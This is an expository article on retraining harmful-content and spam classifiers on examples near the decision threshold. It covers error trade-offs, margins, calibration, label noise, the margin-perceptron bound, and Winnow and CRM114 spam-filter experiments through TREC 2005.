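# Retraining harmful-content classifiers on examples near the decision threshold

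## How a harmful-content classifier decides, and what retraining near the threshold means

A harmful-content classifier is a program that takes a text and outputs a numerical score, which is higher the more likely the text is to be harmful. The operator picks a cut-off, called the operating threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it. Spam filters work this way, as do the tools that social platforms use on posts and the guard models that screen chatbot inputs and outputs.

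People train such a classifier on examples labeled harmful or harmless, and they usually keep training it after deployment as new kinds of text arrive. The obvious examples to add are texts the classifier got wrong. Thick-threshold training also adds texts it got right only narrowly, such as a threat that scored 0.53 when the threshold was 0.50. The name comes from spam filtering, and "thick" refers to the range of scores around the threshold where the method trains even on correctly classified texts.

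### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

*Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008), a survey, distinguishes soft classifiers, which output a score, from hard classifiers, which output only yes or no. Many filters are soft classifiers with a threshold that converts the score to a yes or no. OpenAI's free moderation service provides both outputs. According to its guide, *Moderation*, the service returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories of harm. In the guide's worked example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which raises the flag, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which doesn't. Developers can ignore the flags and set their own thresholds on the scores.

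Wherever the cut-off sits, the system can fail in two ways. A false positive is a harmless text that it blocks, and a false negative is a harmful text that it lets through. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, 50 of them harmful, and the same classifier runs at three different thresholds:

| Operating threshold | Harmful messages blocked | False negatives | False positives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
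| 0.3 | 46 | 4 | 57 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 20 | 4 | 24 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the false negative rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%, and the false positive rate is 19 out of 950, or 2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches six more harmful messages but blocks 38 more harmless ones. A threshold of 0.8 produces the fewest errors, yet it misses 20 of the 50 harmful messages, and a system that blocked nothing would still be 95% accurate. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide when harm is rare, and the choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For email, Cormack judges that losing a genuine message is generally worse than letting spam through, though viruses and phishing may be exceptions. A platform that screens for threats of violence might well consider missing a threat worse than blocking a harmless message.

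Harmful content is often far rarer in real traffic than 50 in 1,000. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, a paper on an earlier version of OpenAI's moderation system, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. At that rate, a million prompts would include 400 with self-harm content, while a false positive rate of 2% would block about 20,000 harmless prompts.

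Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, because the classifier still ranks the messages in the same order. Retraining changes the scores, so it can in principle reduce both kinds of error at once. It also makes before-and-after comparisons harder, because a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing after retraining. OpenAI warns developers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model. A fair comparison either measures one error rate with the other held fixed or covers all thresholds together. The usual measure across all thresholds is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

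### Margin, and the three groups in any labelled set

The margin of an example is how far it lies on the correct side of the threshold. Write $s$ for the score, $t$ for the operating threshold, and $y$ for the label, with $y = +1$ for harmful and $y = -1$ for harmless. The margin is then

$$m = y\,(s - t).$$

With the threshold at 0.50, a harmful message that scores 0.53 has a margin of 0.03. A harmless message with the same score is misclassified, so its margin is −0.03. Margin can also be a distance. A linear classifier represents each text as a point in a space with one dimension per feature (one per word, say), and the threshold is a flat surface that divides this space in two. The margin of a text is its distance from that surface, negative if the text is on the wrong side. Some writers, including Cormack, also refer to the margin of a whole classifier, meaning the distance from the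 surface to the nearest training example.

Once someone has picked a width for the band around the threshold, every labelled set falls into three groups. Take the 1,000 messages again, with the threshold at 0.5, and suppose that 60 of the 971 correct decisions had a margin below 0.1:

| Group | Margin | Messages | Training on all examples | Training on error | Thick-threshold training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
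| Wrong | below 0 | 29 | used | used | used |
| Right but close | 0 to 0.1 | 60 | used | ignored | used |
| Right and far | 0.1 or more | 911 | used | ignored | ignored |
| Examples trained on | | | 1,000 | 29 | 89 |

The argument for using the 60 close calls is that the classifier was only just right about them, so a similar message with two or three words changed could easily land on the other side of the threshold. Training only on errors leaves these messages out, and it also has less material to use as the classifier improves. The classifier probably has little left to learn from the 911 easy messages, but dropping them risks letting it drift on ordinary text. Experiments are needed to determine how these considerations balance out.

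Sorting messages into these groups requires labels, and most traffic has none. A near-threshold example is any input whose score lies close to the operating threshold, whether or not it is labelled. When the labelling budget is limited, teams commonly send these inputs to human reviewers first. This is near-threshold sampling, which the machine-learning literature calls uncertainty sampling. Nobody knows which of the sampled texts were errors and which were close calls until the reviewers have labelled them.

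Sampling only near the threshold also misses high-confidence errors, because their scores lie far from it. For example, Markov and colleagues report that an early version of the OpenAI classifier marked the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence.

### Near-threshold examples are not the same as borderline cases

"Borderline" can describe an example's score or its content, and an example can be borderline in one sense but not the other. A near-threshold example is one that a particular classifier currently scores close to its threshold, and retraining can move that score far away. A borderline case is an input whose content is ambiguous under the policy, so that careful people disagree on its label. Retraining doesn't remove that ambiguity, though a clearer policy might.

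A text can score near the threshold even when it is clearly harmful. Suppose someone writes a death threat, replaces half the letters with digits, and adds three paragraphs of a cake recipe. Any human reader would call it a threat, but a classifier might give it 0.52 if the threats in its training data were mostly spelled normally.

Markov and colleagues label the sentence "I will kill you" as violence when it appears without context, though they grant that it may be unobjectionable in fiction. A reviewer who can't tell whether it comes from a novel or a private message has no good way to decide whether it is harmful. A classifier trained on many such sentences labeled "violence" would probably still score it close to 1.

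Some measured evidence for this second pattern comes from *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026), which studied HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A classifier trained on the majority label was right on 80% of the test posts where the workers agreed and 58% of those where they didn't. When it mislabelled a post that workers had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", it gave the wrong label an average probability of 0.71. This shows that ambiguous content can get a lopsided score, although the average covers only the errors and doesn't describe ambiguous posts in general.

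*Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2024) found that, across three datasets of toxic or offensive posts, classifiers were less confident where human annotators disagreed more. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the paper defines confidence as the probability that the classifier gives to the majority label, averaged over the course of training. By that measure, a classifier that puts 0.71 on the wrong label counts as unconfident. The correlations between confidence and agreement were 0.37, 0.44 and 0.45, which Anand and colleagues call large, but squaring them shows that agreement accounts for only 14 to 20% of the variation in confidence. Ambiguous content and uncertain classification therefore overlap only partly, so a collection of near-threshold examples will include many texts that aren't ambiguous and miss many that are.

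Some designers have tried to make the two coincide. Perspective API, a service for scoring online comments, was one attempt: its documentation, as a user on GitHub quotes it, explains a toxicity score of 0.8 as meaning that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. On that reading a score near 0.5 marks a comment that divides its readers. (The service closes at the end of 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.)

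Thick-threshold training affects these two kinds of post differently. If the disguised death threat scores 0.52, its label is certain, and training moves the score in a direction everyone would endorse. When a truly ambiguous post scores 0.52, training moves its score away from the threshold towards whichever label won the vote. This increases the margin and makes the classifier more certain about a post on which people still disagree.

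### Calibration and label noise

Thick-threshold training relies on the scores that select the examples and the labels attached to them, and both can mislead. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes a spam score of 0.75 as a 75% likelihood that the email is spam. That reading holds only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about three quarters of the emails scoring about 0.75 are spam.

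The standard summary of how far a classifier falls short is the expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to the label it picks, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$. If a classifier is 95% confident in each of 100 predictions and gets 80 right, the error is 15 percentage points.

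Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration error of nine guard models on twelve datasets. The lowest average error was 14.4% on user prompts and 11.4% on chatbot responses, and they regard anything above 10% as poor. The main fault was overconfidence. On one set of prompts, three of the four models whose confidence they plotted made most of their predictions with 90 to 100% confidence.

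When most scores are near 0 or 1, a band from 0.4 to 0.6 would contain very few examples, while the same band on a differently calibrated classifier might contain many. The width of a score band is therefore a poor guide to how many examples it contains. Taking a fixed share of the traffic, such as the 5% of texts closest to the threshold, avoids part of this problem.

Label noise means wrong labels in the training data. It occurs even in spam filtering, where the question is fairly simple. Cormack describes a researcher who carefully sorted the same 1,900 emails twice and contradicted himself on three (0.16%). Hotmail users who classified their own mail made errors 3% of the time, and volunteers in a large web experiment disagreed with one another about 10% of the time.

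Label noise affects selective training more than training on everything. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 messages are mislabelled and the classifier judged all ten correctly. They would be counted as errors, so the error group would grow from 29 to 39, and anyone training only on that group would be using data that is about a quarter mislabelled. If the ten came from the easy messages, adding the 60 close calls would lower the mislabelled share to about 10%, compared with 1% in the full set. These figures are only illustrative, but the same pattern should hold for any reasonably accurate classifier.

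Disagreement between annotators isn't always noise, however. The HateXplain workers also highlighted the words that led them to their label. Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs of workers who had given the same post different labels, one "hate speech" and the other "offensive". In 73% of these pairs, at least 30% of the words highlighted by either worker were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This looks much more like workers drawing the line between the two labels in different places than like carelessness, although three workers per post are too few to rule out a mistake in any particular case.

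### Natural variation and adaptive attackers

Ordinary traffic changes all the time as new slang appears, the news brings new topics, and people misspell things. These changes aren't responses to the classifier, so last month's messages remain a decent guide to next month's. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, changes their inputs in response to the current classifier, and does so again after each retraining. Spammers have done this from early on, altering their messages to get past filters, and filter builders have responded in turn.

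Suppose a spammer's message scores 0.9 and gets blocked. The spammer swaps words until a version scores 0.49 and goes through. Along the way, the filter correctly but narrowly blocked versions that scored 0.55 and 0.52. Training on error ignores those versions, while thick-threshold training uses them, which could plausibly make the next attack harder. But after retraining, the spammer searches again against the new scores, and may need only a few more edits or may find a quite different disguise that scores 0.1.

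In adversarial training, the developer acts as an attacker would, searching by hand or with a program for inputs that the current classifier gets wrong. The developer then trains the classifier on those inputs with the correct labels. Thick-threshold training skips this search and uses whatever near-threshold examples appear in the traffic.

Researchers can use a fixed collection of messages to test whether thick-threshold training, which includes close calls, reduces errors on ordinary traffic compared with training only on errors or on every message. To test whether any gain lasts against an attacker who adapts, they have to let the attacker respond to the retrained classifier, so a fixed collection isn't enough, even if it consists entirely of attacks.

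## From the margin perceptron to thick-threshold training, 1987 to 2004

An early form of thick-threshold training came from physicists who were trying to build memories out of artificial neurons in the 1980s. Researchers in text classification took up the idea in 1997, and the designers of a spam filter did the same in 2004. The physicists also proved what the method achieves, but only for a simple kind of classifier and only on the examples used to train it.

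### A memory that survives wrong bits

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, is about the simplest algorithm for training a linear classifier. It keeps one weight per feature and scores a text by adding up the weights of the features the text contains. It changes those weights only when it misclassifies a text, raising them if the text is harmful and lowering them if it is harmless. It stops as soon as every training example is on the correct side of the dividing surface. Khardon and Wachman (2007) point out in *Noise Tolerant Variants of the Perceptron Algorithm* that the classical perceptron does not guarantee how far from that surface the examples end up.

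Krauth and Mézard (1987), in *Learning algorithms with optimal stability in neural networks*, had a practical reason to care about that distance. They studied networks of $N$ neurons that store patterns in the strengths of their connections. Each neuron is in state +1 or −1, and repeatedly resets its state to the sign of a weighted sum of the other neurons' states. A network that works as a memory can start from a damaged copy of a stored pattern and recover the original.

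Each neuron in such a network acts as a perceptron, with the other neurons' states as features and its own correct state as the label. If its weighted sum for some pattern is only just on the correct side of zero, one wrong bit elsewhere could change the sum's sign. Krauth and Mézard therefore looked for connections that maximise the smallest distance by which any of these sums is on the correct side of zero. They called this distance the stability, $\Delta$, and it is equivalent to a margin.

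They could then calculate how many wrong bits the memory tolerates. If no connection is stronger than $1/\sqrt{N}$, each wrong bit shifts a sum by at most $2/\sqrt{N}$, so the network recovers a pattern in one step as long as fewer than $\Delta\sqrt{N}/2$ bits are wrong.

To get a large margin, Krauth and Mézard had the perceptron update whenever the sum for a pattern is no greater than a positive constant $c$, even if the sum already has the correct sign. They adapted their algorithm from one by Diederich and Opper, which fixed $c$ at 1 and went through the patterns in order. Krauth and Mézard allowed other values of $c$ and always updated on the pattern with the lowest sum.

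### What the rule guarantees

The argument carries over directly to texts. Let $x$ be the list of a text's feature values and $w$ the list of weights, so that the score is $w\cdot x$, and let $y$ be the label, +1 or −1 as before. If every text also gets one extra feature that is always 1, the classifier can learn its cut-off as just another weight, and the threshold can sit at 0. The margin perceptron starts from $w = 0$ and goes through the training examples repeatedly, applying this rule:

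$$\text{if } y(w\cdot x) \le \tau, \text{ replace } w \text{ with } w + yx.$$

This is the ordinary perceptron when $\tau = 0$ and thick-threshold training when $\tau$ is positive, with a band that extends $\tau$ on either side of the threshold.

Suppose that no $x$ is longer than $R$ and that some perfect linear separator exists. Let $u$ be a weight vector of length 1 that separates the examples as widely as possible, and let $\gamma$ be its margin, so that $y(u\cdot x) \ge \gamma$ for every example. Tsampouka and Shawe-Taylor derive bounds for a family of perceptron-like algorithms in *Perceptron-like Large Margin Classifiers*, and for this one the argument takes three steps.

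The first step shows that every update makes progress. It adds $yx$ to $w$, which raises $w\cdot u$ by at least $\gamma$. After $k$ updates, then,

$$\|w\| \ge w\cdot u \ge k\gamma.$$

The next step shows that $w$ can't grow too fast. An update happens only when $y(w\cdot x)$ is at most $\tau$, so

$$\|w + yx\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + 2y(w\cdot x) + \|x\|^2 \le \|w\|^2 + 2\tau + R^2,$$

and after $k$ updates $\|w\|^2$ is at most $k(R^2 + 2\tau)$. Putting the two bounds together gives $k^2\gamma^2 \le k(R^2 + 2\tau)$, and hence

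$$k \le \frac{R^2 + 2\tau}{\gamma^2}.$$

The algorithm must therefore stop after a limited number of updates. When it does, every training example has $y(w\cdot x)$ above $\tau$. An example's distance from the dividing surface is $y(w\cdot x)/\|w\|$, and the bounds above keep $\|w\|$ to at most $(R^2 + 2\tau)/\gamma$. The final margin is therefore at least

$$\frac{\tau\gamma}{R^2 + 2\tau}.$$

With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the numbers look like this:

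| $\tau$ | Updates, at most | Final margin, at least | Share of the best possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.025 | 25% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.033 | 33% |
| 10 | 2,100 | 0.048 | 48% |
| 100 | 20,100 | 0.050 | just under 50% |

Most of the benefit comes from small values of $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ from 0 to 1 triples the worst-case training effort and lifts the guaranteed margin from zero to a third of the best possible margin. Raising it from 10 to 100 increases the worst-case effort almost tenfold but barely improves the guarantee, which can never exceed $\gamma/2$. The zero in the top row means only that the argument provides no guarantee there. An ordinary perceptron may still reach a decent margin by luck.

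A small example shows what the extra updates do. Take a harmful text at the point (1, 0) and a harmless one at (−0.1, −1). The ordinary perceptron updates once, on the harmful text, which makes $w$ equal to (1, 0). The harmless text now scores −0.1, which is on the correct side, so training stops with that text only 0.1 away from the surface. With $\tau = 1$, a score of −0.1 still triggers an update, and $w$ becomes (1.1, 1). The texts then score 1.1 and −1.11, and training ends with the nearer one 0.74 away from the surface. This margin is almost exactly the best any linear separator could achieve on these two texts, and three times what the formula guarantees.

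The limit of one half applies only to this guarantee. Krauth and Mézard proved that if the algorithm always updates on the example with the lowest sum, the margin approaches the best possible one as $c$ grows. Gentile's *A New Approximate Maximal Margin Classification Algorithm* describes an incremental algorithm that reaches a margin of $(1-\alpha)\gamma$ for a chosen $\alpha$, and the number of corrections grows in proportion to $1/\alpha^2$. Reaching 99% of the best margin could therefore take about a hundred times as many corrections as reaching 90%.

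One problem with the simple rule is that the distance required by a fixed band of scores shrinks during training, because a score of $\tau$ corresponds to a distance of $\tau/\|w\|$ and $\|w\|$ grows. Tsampouka and Shawe-Taylor divide the score by $\|w\|$ before comparing it with the required margin, so the distance stays the same throughout.

### What a margin protects against

Suppose a training text $x$ is on the correct side of the decision surface at distance $m$, and someone edits it into $x'$. The score changes by $w\cdot(x' - x)$, which is at most $\|w\|$ times the distance between the two versions. If the versions are less than $m$ apart, the edited text is still on the correct side.

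This guarantee is real, but the distance is measured in feature space and has little to do with meaning. If each feature records whether a particular word is present, replacing one word changes two features by 1 each, which moves the text by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Replacing "kill" with "k1ll" moves it exactly as far as replacing "kill" with "thank". A text needs a margin above 1.41 to guarantee that replacing one word won't change its classification. The margin perceptron guarantees at most half of the best margin, so it could guarantee this only if the best separator had a margin above 2.83.

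Margins measured in different distances protect against different edits. Krauth and Mézard capped the strength of individual connections, which made their margin correspond directly to a number of wrong bits. In simulations with 80 neurons and 40 random patterns, a method that maximised the margin under this cap guaranteed recovery from about 3.3 wrong bits. Their perceptron-style algorithm, which aims for a large margin in ordinary straight-line distance, guaranteed recovery from about 1.7. This suggests that a text classifier could have a large margin in some convenient distance and still have little protection against the edits people actually make.

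The guarantee is also limited to the training texts and small edits to them. It doesn't cover how accurate the classifier will be on new messages. Tsampouka and Shawe-Taylor describe a general belief that large margins help there too, but the derivation above doesn't establish this.

It also assumes that a perfect linear separator exists, which wrong labels can easily rule out. Khardon and Wachman tested the margin perceptron on data of this kind. In one set of artificial examples with 50 features, they flipped a share of the labels at random and compared the ordinary perceptron with the best of several values of $\tau$:

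| Labels flipped | Accuracy, ordinary perceptron | Accuracy, margin perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 97.0% |
| 5% | 81.7% | 89.4% |
| 15% | 71.2% | 81.6% |
| 25% | 59.9% | 70.7% |

These figures somewhat overstate the margin's benefit, because Khardon and Wachman picked $\tau$ with hindsight. When they chose it using the training data alone, accuracy with 5% of labels flipped rose from 81.7% to 87.7%, with each figure uncertain by about 6 points either way. The margin also made training more stable. On the Adult data set, with 20,000 training examples, the standard deviation in accuracy across runs fell from 11.1 points with no margin to 0.6 with the largest $\tau$ they reported. Even larger values hurt performance significantly in preliminary experiments.

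Khardon and Wachman were surprised that the margin helped with wrong labels, since the rule isn't designed to handle them. Correctly labelled examples near the threshold may have diluted the effect of the wrong labels, but they didn't test this explanation.

### Two thresholds for news stories

*Mistake-Driven Learning in Text Categorization* (Dagan, Karov and Roth, 1997) applied the idea to sorting Reuters news stories by topic. It tested the perceptron alongside two versions of Winnow, an algorithm Nick Littlestone published in 1988. Both algorithms update their weights after mistakes, but Winnow multiplies the weights, while the perceptron adds or subtracts. Winnow's method suits text, where a classifier may have to find a few informative words among many thousands. The limit on its mistakes grows in proportion to the number of relevant features but only with the logarithm of the total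 number of features.

They reasoned that many linear classifiers may fit the training stories equally well, and that the one separating the two classes most widely, which they called a "thick" separator, seems most likely to work well on new stories. They also argued that, under certain assumptions, a score converts to a probability through an S-shaped curve, so only scores well away from the threshold indicate much confidence. Pushing the two classes further apart would therefore help a system that ranks documents by score.

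To find a thick separator, they replaced the threshold of 1 during training with two thresholds, 0.9 and 1.1. Any story that scored between them counted as a mistake, even if it was on the correct side of 1. They trained on 2,000 stories and tested on 1,000, then repeated this with separate sets and averaged the two results. They measured the break-even point, where precision (the share of stories assigned to a topic that belong to it) equals recall (the share of stories belonging to the topic that the classifier finds).

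| Algorithm | One threshold | Band from 0.9 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Winnow with negative weights allowed | 64.87% | 69.66% |
| Winnow with positive weights only, adjusted for length | 63.56% | 65.80% |
| Perceptron | 65.91% | 63.05% |

Dagan and colleagues describe these results as improvements and use the band in all their later experiments, but the perceptron got worse, even though it is the algorithm for which the margin guarantee was proved. The guarantee concerns distances on separable training data, while the table shows performance on new stories, so the two don't contradict each other. The band may also have been the wrong width. A perceptron's scores depend on the size of its additive steps, so a band of 0.1 on either side of the threshold could be much too wide or too narrow for it while working well for Winnow. Dagan and colleagues chose the width by rule of thumb and don't explain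 the drop.

### The Winnow update in a spam filter

In 2004, Siefkes, Assis and colleagues applied the rule to spam filtering in *Combining Winnow and Orthogonal Sparse Bigrams for Incremental Spam Filtering*, calling it a "thick threshold". They cite the section of Dagan and colleagues' paper that introduces the two training thresholds. Their spam filter learns from each message once, as it arrives, whereas the earlier system went over its training stories up to 50 times.

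The filter keeps two weights for every feature, one for spam and one for genuine mail, and all of them start at 1.0. It handles each message as follows:

1. It breaks the message into features and counts them. This count is the threshold, so a long message doesn't score highly just because it is long.
2. It adds up the features' spam weights to get a spam score, and their genuine-mail weights to get a genuine-mail score.
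3. It assigns the message to whichever class has the higher score.
4. It receives the correct label and checks both scores against a band that runs from 5% below the threshold to 5% above it. If the score for the correct class isn't above the band, the filter multiplies that class's weights for the message's features by 1.23. If the score for the other class isn't below the band, it multiplies that class's weights by 0.83.

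These multipliers are fairly typical. *A Unified Model of Spam Filtration* (Yerazunis, Chhabra and colleagues, 2005) gives usual ranges of 1.1 to 1.35 for the increase, called promotion, and 0.8 to 0.9 for the decrease, called demotion.

The classifier skips retraining on a message only if the correct class scores more than 5% above the threshold and the other class more than 5% below it. The gap between the two scores is then more than a tenth of the number of features. Without the band, a gap of any size can be enough to skip retraining. The band resembles the perceptron's margin, but the derivation above doesn't apply to Winnow because Winnow updates its weights by multiplication. Siefkes and colleagues don't offer a separate derivation.

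For example, a spam message with ten features, eight with a weight of 1.0 and two with a weight of 1.15, has a spam score of 10.3. If we consider only this score and the threshold is 10, the filter catches the message, so training on error would leave the weights unchanged. Thick-threshold training updates them anyway because 10.3 is inside the band from 9.5 to 10.5. The update multiplies all ten weights by 1.23, which raises the score to 12.67.

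Suppose a variant of the message arrives, with the two heavier words replaced by words with a weight of 0.8 each. Before the update, it would have scored 9.6 and passed. After the update, the eight shared words contribute 9.84 and the new words 1.6, for a total of 11.44, so the filter catches it. The update works on this new variant because most of its words also appeared in the close call.

The same mechanism can harm genuine mail. Imagine a genuine message that contains the eight shared words and two others with a weight of 0.7. It scored a safe 9.4 before the update and scores 11.24 after it, which is a false positive. Once the filter learns the correct label, it multiplies those ten weights by 0.83. The scores develop like this:

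| Message | At the start | After training on the spam message | After training on the genuine message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original spam | 10.30 | 12.67 | 11.00 |
| Spam variant | 9.60 | 11.44 | 9.77 |
| Genuine message | 9.40 | 11.24 | 9.33 |

The original spam ends up outside the band because its two distinctive words have kept their higher weights. But the variant gets through again, because its score had risen only through the eight shared words, and the genuine message brought their weights back to about 1.02. If those words had been typical of spam, fewer genuine messages would have lowered their weights, and the gain would probably have lasted longer. How much training on a message near the threshold helps a filter catch variants therefore depends on which words the messages share and on what other mail arrives afterwards.

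The example also simplifies the features. The real filter uses pairs of words that occur within five words of each other, so replacing one word in the middle of a message can change eight features. A spammer who swaps one word therefore changes the real filter's score more than the example suggests.

### The 2004 experiment

Siefkes and colleagues tested their filter on a public collection of 4,147 messages from the SpamAssassin project. It contained 1,397 spam messages, 2,500 genuine messages classed as easy and 250 classed as hard. They shuffled the collection into ten different orders. In each run the filter started with no knowledge, classified one message at a time, and learned the correct label after each decision. The last 500 messages of each run served as the test set, and the 1,000 before them were used to choose the settings. The table gives the error rate for three band widths,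 with the average number of errors per run in brackets:

| Messages counted | No band | 5% either side | 10% either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 500 | 0.68% (3.4) | 0.32% (1.6) | 0.44% (2.2) |
| Preceding 1,000 | 0.88% (8.8) | 0.49% (4.9) | 0.56% (5.6) |
| All 4,147 | 1.77% (73.5) | 1.32% (54.7) | 1.38% (57.1) |

The 5% band more than halved the error rate on the test set, but the difference averaged only 1.8 errors per run. Across all ten runs, the filter made 34 errors without the band and 16 with it, out of 5,000 decisions. The runs aren't independent, since they all draw on the same messages, and a message used to test the filter in one run may have been used to choose its settings in another. The paper reports no measure of the variation between runs.

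In another experiment in the paper, Siefkes and colleagues kept the band at 5% and tried six combinations of promotion and demotion factors, which gave between 1.6 and 2.4 errors on the last 500 messages. Changing the promotion factor from 1.23 to 1.25 raised the number from 1.6 to 2.2, the same increase as doubling the width of the band, so there is little reason to think that 5% is better than 10%. However, the filter without a band did worse than all six combinations on the last 500 messages, the preceding 1,000 and the full run. On the full run, where there are enough errors for chance to matter less, the band cut them by about a quarter. Having some band therefore seems to help on this collection, although the size of the benefit is uncertain.

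Even with no band, the filter sometimes trains on messages it classified correctly, so the comparison isn't quite between thick-threshold training and training on error. This happens when both scores fall on the same side of the threshold and the correct class has the higher score. If a spam message has a spam score of 12 and a genuine-mail score of 11 against a threshold of 10, the filter classifies it correctly but still lowers the genuine-mail weights. A filter that trained strictly on its errors might have done better or worse than the filter in the "no band" column.

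Shuffling also spreads each type of spam across the whole run, so by the time the filter reaches the last 500 messages it has probably seen similar ones. A filter in use, by contrast, has to classify each day's mail using only what it learned from earlier days. The collection was fixed too, so spammers could not adapt to the filter. The experiment therefore measures how well the filter learns a stable mixture of mail.

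Siefkes and colleagues nevertheless claim that the thick threshold produces a classifier "that is more robust when classifying borderline instances". They seem to mean messages near the threshold, but they only count errors over the whole mixture, not separately for those messages or for messages with ambiguous content. The 250 hard genuine messages would have made a natural test.

It also doesn't separate blocked genuine mail from missed spam, even though Siefkes and colleagues consider blocked mail the worse mistake. They suggest favouring genuine mail by multiplying the spam score by, say, 0.99 before comparing the two classes. Without separate counts, we can't tell whether the 1.8 errors that the band removed from each test run were mostly missed spam or mostly blocked genuine mail.

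## What spam filters gained and what it cost, 2004 to 2008

A thick threshold makes a filter train more often. In December 2004, Fidelis Assis, a co-author of that year's Winnow experiment, measured both the errors and the extra training for two other filters. Errors kept falling as he thickened the threshold, but each further error avoided took more training than the last. Of the later experiments, which used much larger collections of mail, one found that a thick threshold made little difference for a different kind of classifier, and others showed that wrong labels can badly damage a filter.

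### Errors and updates in two filters

Both of Assis's filters, OSB and OSBF, are part of CRM114, William Yerazunis's free software for classifying text. OSB uses the same word pairs as the Winnow filter. It uses its training messages to estimate how strongly each pair indicates spam, and combines these estimates with Bayes' rule. OSBF works in much the same way but gives little weight to pairs that are about equally common in spam and genuine mail.

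CRM114 reports scores in a unit called pR. Assis, Yerazunis and colleagues (2005) define it in *CRM114 versus Mr. X* as the base-10 logarithm of the probability ratio:

$$\text{pR} = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{one class})}{P(\text{other class})}.$$

The threshold is 0, where the two classes are equally probable. With a thickness of 10, the filter trains on any message whose correct class scores below +10. A score of +10 means odds of ten billion to one in favor of that class.

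The filters easily reach those odds, extreme as they sound for a close call. Under OSB's formula, a pair that has occurred ten times in spam and never in genuine mail gets a spam probability of $0.5 + 10/(16 \times 11)$, or about 0.557. The odds are then 1.26 to 1, or 0.1 pR. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from different pairs as if they were independent, so a hundred such pairs produce about 10 pR. A message of fewer than 30 words can contain that many pairs. This example ignores the different weights that OSB gives to near and distant pairs. Because each word appears in several pairs, the filter counts much of its evidence more than once, which makes its probabilities far too extreme.

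Assis ran both filters on the 4,147 SpamAssassin messages, in six sets of ten shuffled orders. Yerazunis (2004) quoted the results in a message to the CRM114 mailing list:

| Thickness (pR) | OSBF errors, last 500 | OSBF trainings, last 500 | OSBF trainings, all 4,147 | OSB errors, last 500 | OSB trainings, last 500 | OSB trainings, all 4,147 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 92 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 80 |
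| 1 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 107 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 102 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 10.1 | 173 | 2.4 | 15.6 | 229 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 16.9 | 263 | 2.1 | 37.9 | 473 |

At a thickness of 0 the filter trains only on its errors, so the two counts are equal. Going from 0 to 10 cut OSBF's errors by 77% and OSB's by 56%. For the last 500 messages, where the errors and trainings cover the same mail, we can work out how many extra trainings went with each error avoided:

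| Change in thickness | OSBF | OSB |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 to 5 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| 5 to 10 | 13.6 | 74 |

The first step added almost no training for OSBF. With a thickness of 1, it trained on about 2.6 errors and 2 close calls, compared with 4.4 errors before. The last step added a lot of training for both filters, although the figure of 74 is uncertain because it is based on a difference of only 0.3 errors per run.

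These ratios leave out the training on earlier messages, which also helped prevent errors in the last 500. We can't calculate the same ratio for the whole run because we know the total number of errors only at a thickness of 0, where it equals the number of trainings (92 for OSBF and 80 for OSB).

The same thickness setting led to different amounts of training in OSB and OSBF. At 10 pR, OSB trained on 11% of all messages and OSBF on 6%, so an operator who copied the setting from one filter to the other could nearly double or halve the amount of training.

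Assis doesn't report how much results varied between runs, but errors fell at every step for both filters, so the band very probably helped on this collection. But his tests, like the Winnow experiment, used a small, shuffled set of mail.

### Larger tests that didn't isolate the band

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST, added a spam track in 2005. Cormack and Lynam (2005) describe it in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*. The test software gave each filter one message at a time, in chronological order. The filter returned a yes-or-no decision and a score, and the software revealed the correct label before giving it the next message.

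The track covered 53 filters, 44 of them from twelve participating groups. Its main public collection of 92,189 messages combined genuine mail from the energy company Enron with about 50,000 more recent spam messages. The organisers had altered the spam's headers so that it appeared to have reached Enron's mail server. Three private collections, each from one person's mail, held another 226,293 messages.

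The main measure was (1-ROCA)%, which is 100 times one minus the AUC, so lower is better. CRM114's four entries did well on it:

| Entry | Band | Public collection | Mr. X | S. B. | T. M. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSBF | 10 pR | 0.169 | 0.311 | 2.393 | 0.790 |
| Winnow | Thick threshold | 0.122 | 0.051 | 1.888 | 0.166 |
| OSB, repeated pairs counted once | 20 pR | 0.042 | 0.177 | 0.231 | 0.195 |
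| OSB | 20 pR | 0.049 | 0.218 | 0.393 | 0.272 |
| Median entry | | 0.861 | 1.613 | 2.845 | 2.712 |

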